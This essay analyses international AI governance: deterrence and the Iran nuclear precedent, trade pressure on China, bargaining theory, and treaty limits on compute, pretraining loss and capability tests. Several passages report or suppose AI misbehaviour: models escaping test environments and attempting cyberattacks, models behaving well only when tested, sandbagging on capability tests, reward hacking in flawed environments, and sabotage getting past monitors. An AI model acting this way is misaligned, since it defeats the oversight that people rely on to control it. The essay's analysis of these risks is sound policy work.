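Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is a good test because its opponents have tried almost everything, including a negotiated agreement.

The world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and the United States and Europe later added severe restrictions on Iranian oil and banking. The sanctions helped bring Iran to serious negotiations, but they took years to do so and impoverished many ordinary Iranians. Meanwhile, the programme grew from fewer than 200 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000.

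In the late 2000s the United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges destroy themselves. The attack delayed enrichment without killing anyone. But the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay, and Iran replaced the broken machines. The worm also spread to computers outside Iran, which exposed the operation in 2010.

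The 2015 nuclear deal offered Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for limits and inspections. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and gave up most of its stockpile. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties let Iran keep some centrifuges and accepted that many of the limits would expire after 10 or 15 years.

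President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The sanctions put great pressure on Iran's economy, but he didn't get the stricter deal he wanted. Iran kept to the original deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days that month. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but inspectors have never seen. The bombing did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, but it also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's uranium stockpile. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile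 Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

In November, Iran still barred inspectors from every site that Israel and the United States had bombed. The IAEA didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that it let inspectors back in (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium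 raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)). *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R in Gulf News, reported that Iran had raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%.

Without the strikes, Iran might have built a bomb by now. But inspectors had their best view of the programme when Iran was getting something in return, and they lost it when Iran's opponents used force. MAIM depends on states being able to see their rivals' projects, so it may deter them only until somebody carries out the threat.

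Iran also had no nuclear weapons and could not defend its airspace. Coercing a great power would be harder, and its AI researchers could take copies of their models and methods elsewhere. To replace an agreement, coercion would have to keep working until someone knew how to build superintelligence safely, even as the rival learned from each attack.

### Using trade to bring China to a deal

Coercion may be more useful as a way to get an agreement. In September 2026, after unreleased AI models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. The following month, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) proposed a way to get China to slow down too. The paper argues that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes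 that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

China might object to a deal that slowed both countries by the same proportion, because the American lead would last as long as the deal did. A threat to restrict trade makes refusing the deal more expensive, but it doesn't make staying behind more attractive. If Chinese leaders believe that permanent inferiority endangers their rule, they will probably accept the economic losses. The threat is more likely to succeed if the terms also let China catch up, or protect it in some other way from American dominance.

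Goldstein and Salib may overstate how much second place matters to China. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use is as important as having the best model. A government that thinks this way might accept a lag in frontier models if it could still buy chips and sell its products. It would also see less urgency in making a deal.

The United States still has trade leverage over China, but it is shrinking. According to ChinaFile, China depends less on the American market than it once did and has more ways to retaliate. Recent chip sales allow Washington to threaten a cutoff, but it can't recall chips that have already arrived, and it would have to convince Beijing that it was willing to stop the sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as torn between bargaining with China and enforcing strict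 controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues that AI safety talks should be kept separate from economic competition. Chinese state-affiliated media have warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China, and a threat to restrict trade would seem to confirm that suspicion. Thorbecke has the modest goal of helping each side understand what the other fears and how it manages the risks, and her advice suits early talks with that aim. It is less clear that goodwill alone would persuade either country to accept a binding limit on its most valuable technology.

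Pressure also has to come with a believable promise to end it. China's negotiators will know that the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to the nuclear deal's main limits. They could reasonably ask for relief that a later president would find hard to reverse.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that even the threat of sabotage could lead to cooperation, because rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. Draft treaties on AI include enforcement articles for the same reason. But trade restrictions are better suited than sabotage to the period before a deal. A government can lift them the day its rival signs, but it can't undo an attack on a data centre, and the rival may have moved its work somewhere harder to inspect by the time it signs.

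## The case for an agreement before deployment

Trade pressure is only worth applying if the agreement it might produce would be better than the alternatives. Belfield argued that it would be. Great powers rarely tolerate threats to their security, economies or status, so they are unlikely to let a rival deploy advanced AI unopposed. Trying to stop the rival by force could end in catastrophe. An agreement may therefore be the least bad response, even if the two sides struggle to reach one and to trust each other afterwards.

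Because this argument compares options, a critic has to show that some other response would turn out better, not just that an agreement would be difficult. But even if great powers are unlikely to accept a rival's deployment, acceptance could still be their wisest course, and then the right advice would be to persuade reluctant governments to accept. Belfield therefore needs the stronger premise that acceptance would leave a state worse off than trying for a deal, which depends on how likely a deal is to hold. He was unsure whether states could make their promises believable enough, and claimed only that an agreement might be the best option and deserved more study.

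### Why a deal should exist

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the result they expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set out to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to do so.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 to each. If they fight, A has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, and the conflict costs each side 5. A can expect 70 − 5 = 65 from fighting, and B 30 − 5 = 25. Any split that gives A between 65 and 75 is better for both than a conflict. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c_A* and *c_B*, measured as shares of the prize, this "bargaining range" runs from *p* − *c_A* to *p* + *c_B*. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

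The stronger side gets a better deal, but its strength doesn't by itself make war more likely (IGCC 2025, an overview essay on this theory from the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation). If A's chance of winning were 90%, the range would move to between 85 and 95 but stay just as wide.

The result assumes that governments don't prefer a gamble to a certain outcome of the same average value, and that they can divide the prize. A throne, for example, is hard to divide between two princes. But most disputes involve several issues, and states can offer money or concessions on another issue, so Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. States could bargain over when to deploy a superintelligence, what to use it for and who gets the benefits, even if control of it looks indivisible.

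Deals can also fail because the two sides disagree about their relative strength. If A believes it has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 85. If B believes A's chance is 70%, it will concede no more than 75. Talking may not resolve this, since each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia could then have prepared for the attack.

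AI could produce similar disagreements, since states struggle to see how far their rivals have progressed. Treaty inspections could help, although Delaney cautions in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (2025) that a state might also become more alarmed by what it learned.

### Why advanced AI makes promises hard to believe

A deal can fail even when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose A is about to deploy advanced AI, which will raise its chance of winning a conflict from 70% to 95%. A promises that after deployment it will still take only 70 of a prize worth 100, leaving B with 30. B would accept this, because it expects only 25 from acting now.

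Once A has deployed, however, it can expect 95 − 5 = 90 from a conflict and has no reason to settle for less. B will get at most 10, and A could demand everything, because B's expected value from fighting has fallen to 5 − 5 = 0. B can foresee this, so it acts while it can still expect 25. A then gets 65 instead of the 70 it would have accepted. Both sides lose because A can't make its promise believable, which is the commitment problem.

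The change in A's position gives it a reason to break the promise even if it isn't unusually aggressive or dishonest, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that a declining state may start a war without fearing an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, so the promise would not have been worth making. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

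Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can also cause wars when one side would gain by striking first, or when the states are bargaining over something that will bring future power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. If B let A deploy advanced AI, it would be making a similar concession, because the AI would give A the means to break the agreement.

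A could try to compensate B in advance. Suppose A lets B have the whole prize until deployment and takes everything afterwards. B would prefer this to fighting only if more than a quarter of the prize's total value came before deployment. That is very unlikely with two years' warning and a technology that might shape the world for generations.

### How large the shift would be

The commitment problem depends on the 95% figure, which is an assumption. Some forecasters think the real shift could be at least that large. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. Delaney estimates that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

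Fearon disagrees, although his own theory explains why such a shift would be dangerous. In an essay for RAND's collection on the AGI race, he points to North Korea. Its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States hasn't been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme despite having a far larger arsenal. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the one with the better army. If he is right, deployment might raise A's chance from 70% to only 75%. A would then expect 70 from fighting, which would still leave room for a deal that gave B more than 25.

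However, B will act on its beliefs, which could be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm an opponent could lead to an attack even if no AI could provide that ability. A treaty may therefore have to address fear of a shift that never happens.

### What a treaty would have to do

A treaty can solve the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power or by binding A after it. Prevention can still allow A to gain some power. In the example, B can still get 25 from a later deal if A's chance of winning rises no higher than 80% and A takes no more than it could expect from fighting.

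A rising state may agree to limit its own strength for this reason. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the others' incentive to attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives as examples demilitarised zones and states that abandon weapons programmes to avoid a preventive war. With AI, A could delay deployment or let B advance at the same pace. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither would fear coming second.

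Binding A after it has deployed is harder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that as its power grows, any penalty that looks large today could seem trivial. Another is that its intentions might not last, since governments change and leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

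Public promises put a government's reputation at stake, but voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country gained from it. A state that dominated the world would also have less reason to care what foreigners thought. Spending money to prove good intentions works no better, because an aggressive state would be at least as willing to pay. It has more to gain from not being attacked before it is strong enough to ignore its promises.

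Patell and Guest see more potential in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. In the example, A gains 20 by taking 90 instead of the 70 it promised, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 20. If A could take everything, the deposit would have to be worth more than 30. It would also have to keep its value after AI had made A much richer, and be held where A could not use its new power to take it back.

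A still stronger guarantee would make it impossible for A to exploit its advantage. Developers might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help conquer another country even when its own government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse such requests reliably. Patell and Guest add that an apparently harmless system might invent something useful for conquest, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions. Making a system's behaviour permanent would also be dangerous, because people might later need to correct it.

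These difficulties make preventing the shift look more promising than binding A afterwards. But binding A doesn't have to work perfectly if B is unsure what will happen. Suppose B expects 30 if A keeps its word or gains no decisive advantage, and 10 if A gains one and exploits it. If B thinks the second outcome has probability *q*, waiting is worth 30 − 20*q*, which is at least as good as acting now if *q* is 25% or less. For example, *q* is 25% if B thinks A has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance of exploiting it. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war, as Patell and Guest argue, particularly if B also expects to catch up later.

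### How likely success has to be

The same example shows how likely an agreement must be to succeed before it is the best choice. The figures are only illustrative. Accepting A's deployment is worth 10 to B, acting now is worth 25, and a successful agreement, which A signs in time and keeps, is worth 30.

If the attempt fails, B may end up with 10, as though it had accepted from the start. An attempt that succeeds with probability *s* is worth 30*s* + 10(1 − *s*), which exceeds 25 only if *s* is above 75%. If B let its guard down during the agreement and failure leaves it with nothing, *s* must be above 83%.

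These thresholds are high because conflict costs B so little in the example. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more. The table raises B's cost of acting now and leaves the other assumptions unchanged:

| Cost of conflict to B | Value of accepting | Value of acting now | Success rate needed if failure leaves B with 10 | Success rate needed if failure leaves B with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
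| 5 | 10 | 25 | 75% | 83% |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | 25% | 50% |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | Any chance | 33% |

Belfield's argument is therefore strongest when conflict would be ruinous. A state facing a weak rival may reasonably prefer coercion, as Israel did when it bombed the Syrian reactor. Between nuclear powers, the main alternative to an agreement is to accept the other side's deployment. In the bottom row, B should accept A's deployment if it thinks a deal has less than a one-in-three chance of succeeding and expects to be left with nothing if the deal fails.

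The value of accepting is also the figure that analysts dispute most. It falls towards zero if A might lose control of its AI and harm everyone, and then even a poor chance of a deal would be worth taking. If nuclear weapons would still protect B, as Fearon believes, accepting might be worth nearly 30 and a treaty would add little. Acceptance would also be more attractive if the losing state got some spill-over benefits, which Roussel and colleagues consider possible, or if it had the kind of resilience that RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy recommends.

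### Whether a deal needs a threat behind it

B prefers a deal, but A must want one too. In the original example, an agreement gives A 70. If A refuses, it gets 65 when B acts and at least 90 when B gives in. A will therefore prefer to sign only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to act.

A reader of Belfield's essay raised a similar objection in 2022, arguing that a credible threat of invasion would be the strongest reason for a state to accept limits on its deployment, and that other countries might jointly make that threat. This makes an agreement look less like an alternative to coercion, and harder to reach if the threat isn't believable. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. It also judged an attack more likely when a state wanted to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than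 when it wanted to prevent a rival's monopoly. If A's leaders share that view, they may expect B to give in.

B's threat doesn't need to be as certain if a conflict would hurt A more. If A's loss from fighting before deployment were 30 instead of 5, A would prefer the agreement whenever it thought B was more than 40% likely to act. Nuclear powers can inflict such losses, but they are less likely to carry out the threat because they would suffer losses too.

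Fear of an accident could also give A a reason to agree. Suppose that deploying without an agreement carries a risk of a catastrophe that would leave A with nothing, and that the agreement would remove this risk. If the risk is above 22%, A prefers the agreement even if B would certainly never act. A 10% risk would not be enough alone, but it would lower the chance of B acting above which A prefers the agreement from 80% to 69%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Research that helps governments agree on the size of these dangers could therefore partly substitute for a threat from B.

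Belfield thought the best solution might combine all three responses. He suggested that arms control and deterrence arguably reinforced each other during the Cold War. Very careful threats against unilateral deployment might likewise push states back to negotiations, and any deployment they agreed on would still require some acceptance and trust. He also distinguished strengthening a country's AI programme to gain bargaining power from trying to win outright, which he considered dangerous. The distinction is sensible, but a rival may not be able to tell which one a government is doing.

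Clear rules could make threats less dangerous. In RAND's collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage contrasts a pre-emptive strike with a threat to punish violations of agreed safety and security standards. A state facing such a threat knows what it must do to avoid punishment. Brundage also wants rewards for compliance, such as early access to some of AI's commercial benefits. In the example, if a reward raised the agreement's value to A from 70 to 80, B would need to threaten only a 40% chance of action instead of 80%. A believable offer may therefore be as useful as a believable threat, and it carries less risk of war.

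### Deals that fail or favour a cheat

A failed negotiation could leave B worse off than if it had never negotiated, because A might keep talking until it was ready to deploy and B could no longer act effectively. But if the talks fail early and B can see that they have failed, B loses little, since it can still do what it would have done without them. B should therefore insist that A pause the relevant training during the talks, and should keep its other options open until a deal is in force.

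Slowing AI down might carry a different danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in RAND's collection that the greatest risk lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. If so, a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners. A treaty that delayed AI would be open to Kreps's objection if it did not let states see each other's work, but one that did could reduce the ambiguity even while prolonging the wait.

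An agreement could also favour whoever breaks it. If A secretly deploys, it gets 65 if B discovers this and responds in time, and at least 90 otherwise. A gains by cheating whenever the chance of discovery and timely response is below 80%. Even if B discovers the deployment, it must still be willing and able to respond.

How much a state gains by cheating depends partly on how quickly the other side can catch up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares an agreement that states monitor with one whose rules are built into their AI chips. Either side can suddenly abandon the monitored agreement, but the other can then do the same immediately, so the cheat gains only a small lead. Under the chip-based agreement, if one state has secretly learned to disable the restrictions on its chips, its rival may need much longer to disable those on its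 own. The ability to leave quickly could therefore discourage cheating, although a false alarm could also end the agreement quickly.

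## Clauses on when a system may be trained and deployed

An agreement to delay deployment is worth little unless both states know what condition would end the delay. Belfield suggested that nobody should deploy advanced AI until it was "provably aligned", meaning that its developer could prove it would pursue the intended goals. He thought governments might well accept this condition, because hardly anyone wants an AI that nobody controls, but said someone would first have to work out how a developer could demonstrate alignment.

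### Why nobody can prove alignment yet

Engineers can prove some things about software, such as that a program will never divide by zero, but they need an exact statement of the claim and a program whose steps they can follow. They have neither for large AI models. Nobody has an exact definition of "pursues the goals its developers intend", and developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that produce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that nobody can fully explain a model's choices from these weights or be sure how it would behave in unfamiliar circumstances.

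Testing is the usual substitute for proof, but it can only show that failures are rare. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that passed a million tests could therefore still fail about 3,000 times in a billion decisions. That would be excellent for an office assistant, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be irreversible. This limit also holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, so a perfect score becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable.

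A treaty that demanded proof would therefore amount to an indefinite ban. Some people want one, but a government that signed in the hope of deploying within a few years would soon feel cheated. Negotiators would do better to either ban deployment openly or set a condition that developers could meet.

### Conditions a developer could meet

States could agree on a set of tests before training starts and allow deployment if the system passes. Tests of dangerous abilities are the easiest to agree on. For example, an evaluator can ask a model to break into a dummy computer network and see whether it succeeds. If a model can't do anything very dangerous, its intentions matter less. But advanced AI is by definition powerful enough to threaten other states, so it would fail any test that required it to be incapable of serious harm. These tests can identify which systems need stricter conditions,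 but they can't show that those systems are safe.

A more flexible condition is a safety case that the other state accepts, because the developer could use whatever evidence suited its system. But a published case can be inadequate, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a numerical limit. A rival state might also reject a sound case to delay the other. The treaty would have to specify in advance what a safety case must show and what counts as a valid objection.

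States could also wait for a milestone in the general ability to monitor AI. They might require, for example, that monitors catch 99% of the sabotage that testers plant in an AI agent's work. Even then, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. A useful milestone would therefore have to cover a whole period of use as well as single attempts. The oversight measurements that Anthropic publishes could help negotiators choose a realistic figure. They would have to recheck that figure for each generation of models, since a monitor that works on one may fail on the next.

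### The MIRI draft

All these conditions apply to systems that are already at least partly built. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to act earlier. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They would prefer to limit what new models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they would limit compute instead.

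The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would first have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could inspect saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could also make exceptions, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

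Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. The same chips would need almost two years to reach 10^24, which helps explain why the draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had published the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. The draft would let people keep using these models but would limit post-training, the further training done after pretraining, to 10^23 FLOP.

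The ban would have covered some leading models of its day, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft defends the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and that a margin is needed in case methods become more efficient. It compares the limit to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, since states find it harder to argue about a number than about a word such as "dangerous". The drawback is that the world would give up useful AI that might have been safe.

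### A wider ban and a conditional one

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and predictions of dangerous abilities. Miotti's lower limit is a tenth of MIRI's, but his treaty leaves each government to regulate its own developers in this range, whereas MIRI's would let a rival's inspectors veto each run.

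Miotti's upper limit is also much wider because it covers deployment, possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would outlaw all the 50 to 100 models that MIRI would allow people to keep. That might have been practical in 2023, when there were few such models, but it would now mean taking away software that people use every day. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need. This closes a gap in the compute limit, but it depends on definitions that a developer could dispute. The definition of compute is open to dispute too, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, whereas developers now do much of their training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

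The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would let developers train AI above a compute threshold under strict oversight, including audits of their models and security. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

This treaty would be easier to sign because it requires little of a government until the institutes order a pause. But the institutes might not recognise the danger in time. MIRI's draft rejects waiting because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controlling it means controlling every computer that can run it. A conditional treaty also postpones the hardest decision until one state is close to a decisive system, when that state has the most to gain by refusing to stop. The promise to pause would be more believable if auditors already had access to the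 developer and both states had practised a pause on a less important model.

### How a fixed cap loses force

A compute cap becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows a developer to train a system that would have taken *C* × *g^t* at the start. To stay equally strict, the cap must fall to *C*/*g^t*.

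MIRI's draft uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Since METR found that AI progress had roughly doubled in pace by late 2026, a faster rate is worth considering too. The table shows what happens to a cap of 10^24 FLOP if efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year:

| Years | Starting-year equivalent, threefold growth | Starting-year equivalent, sixfold growth | Cap needed, threefold growth | Cap needed, sixfold growth |
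|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After two years at the sixfold rate, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 at the start. After a little over two and a half years, the same 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. To prevent this, states would need to have lowered the cap by then to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in a week. At the threefold rate, the cap would have to reach that level after about four years. Eventually states would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and his co-authors consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

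Efficiency would probably grow more slowly under a treaty, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. But it can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Miotti would have states review the cap at least once a year, which might be too late after a discovery like that. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the coalition's governing council would have to approve the change. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. This is probably its most controversial clause, but without a similar restriction the cap would soon become ineffective.

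### Limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would deal with part of this problem automatically, because a developer that found a more efficient way to pretrain would reach the limit with less compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross each limit until people had become better, by some concrete measure, at understanding and monitoring AI.

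Pachocki's proposal was part of a wider discussion of "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the proposal and hoped that companies would agree on limits. But Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki specified neither a limit nor a milestone. Pachocki also didn't say who would check that companies complied.

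OpenAI released the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the newest models less than 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% to 45%. Pachocki associated the lower loss with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, even though the rise in probability seems modest. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.02 below the best current model's loss would have allowed 11 months of progress at the old rate, but would allow about seven weeks at the new one.

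Overall progress might not have sped up as much as the sudden change suggests. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the code sample was small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Broader indices of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't capture, but this is still a hypothesis.

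Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with his own company's loss curve and three objections to a loss limit. The most important is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
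| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different scores (130, 133 and 140) despite having nearly the same loss.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose the loss may not fall below 0.80 and a model has reached 0.78. The company could have the model give 2% of its probability to a meaningless extra token. Every correct token would then get 98% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, to the loss. The model would now comply, and the company could remove the extra token before using it. In a cruder example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss but could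 still be extremely capable.

Auditors would catch both tricks, but they would have more trouble with changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new training objective or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a model can be more accurate than another and still score worse if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

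Kaplan also objects that a loss limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Developers run this training in simulated tasks called environments, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

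Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what worries other governments. But a developer can measure the first two properly only after training the model, and by then it has already deployed advanced AI in Belfield's sense. A rival government is also unlikely to accept an index that an American company designed and calculates.

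Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a loss limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard over time. They think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can currently compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. However, Larsen and his co-authors also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If so, a loss limit by itself would come too late to prevent this.

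### Choosing between compute, loss and capability

The three measures become available at different times:

| Threshold | When states can apply it | What it misses | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | More efficient methods | Hide chips or under-report a run |
| Loss | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the model's predictions look worse |
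| Capability tests | On a partly or fully trained model | Abilities that nobody tested | Train the model to underperform |

Compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can state with much confidence before a run begins, so it is the best way to decide which runs need permission, though a poor way to judge whether a finished system is safe. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute used for that reasoning.

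Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but they soon become too easy for the best models, as Kinniment and colleagues found. A treaty that named a particular test would soon be out of date. It could instead name the abilities that matter, such as carrying out AI research without human help, and let technical experts from both sides replace the tests.

Loss is most useful as a warning between these stages. If a run that a developer had declared as routine produced an unexpectedly low loss, inspectors would have a reason to stop it and test the model early. Loss doesn't have to measure capability exactly to be useful in this way. Using all three measures would make an agreement harder to evade than using any single limit, but it would also give a rival's inspectors a much closer look at the developer's methods.

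### Use inside the developer's organisation

MIRI's draft does little to restrict how people use existing models. MIRI argues for stopping early, while controls on training would still be enough. It concedes that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, states would also have to control how developers run it, because the model could find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware. Relying on training controls alone was reasonable in 2025, but AI already seems to be speeding up research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now would probably have to include a clause on internal use from the start.

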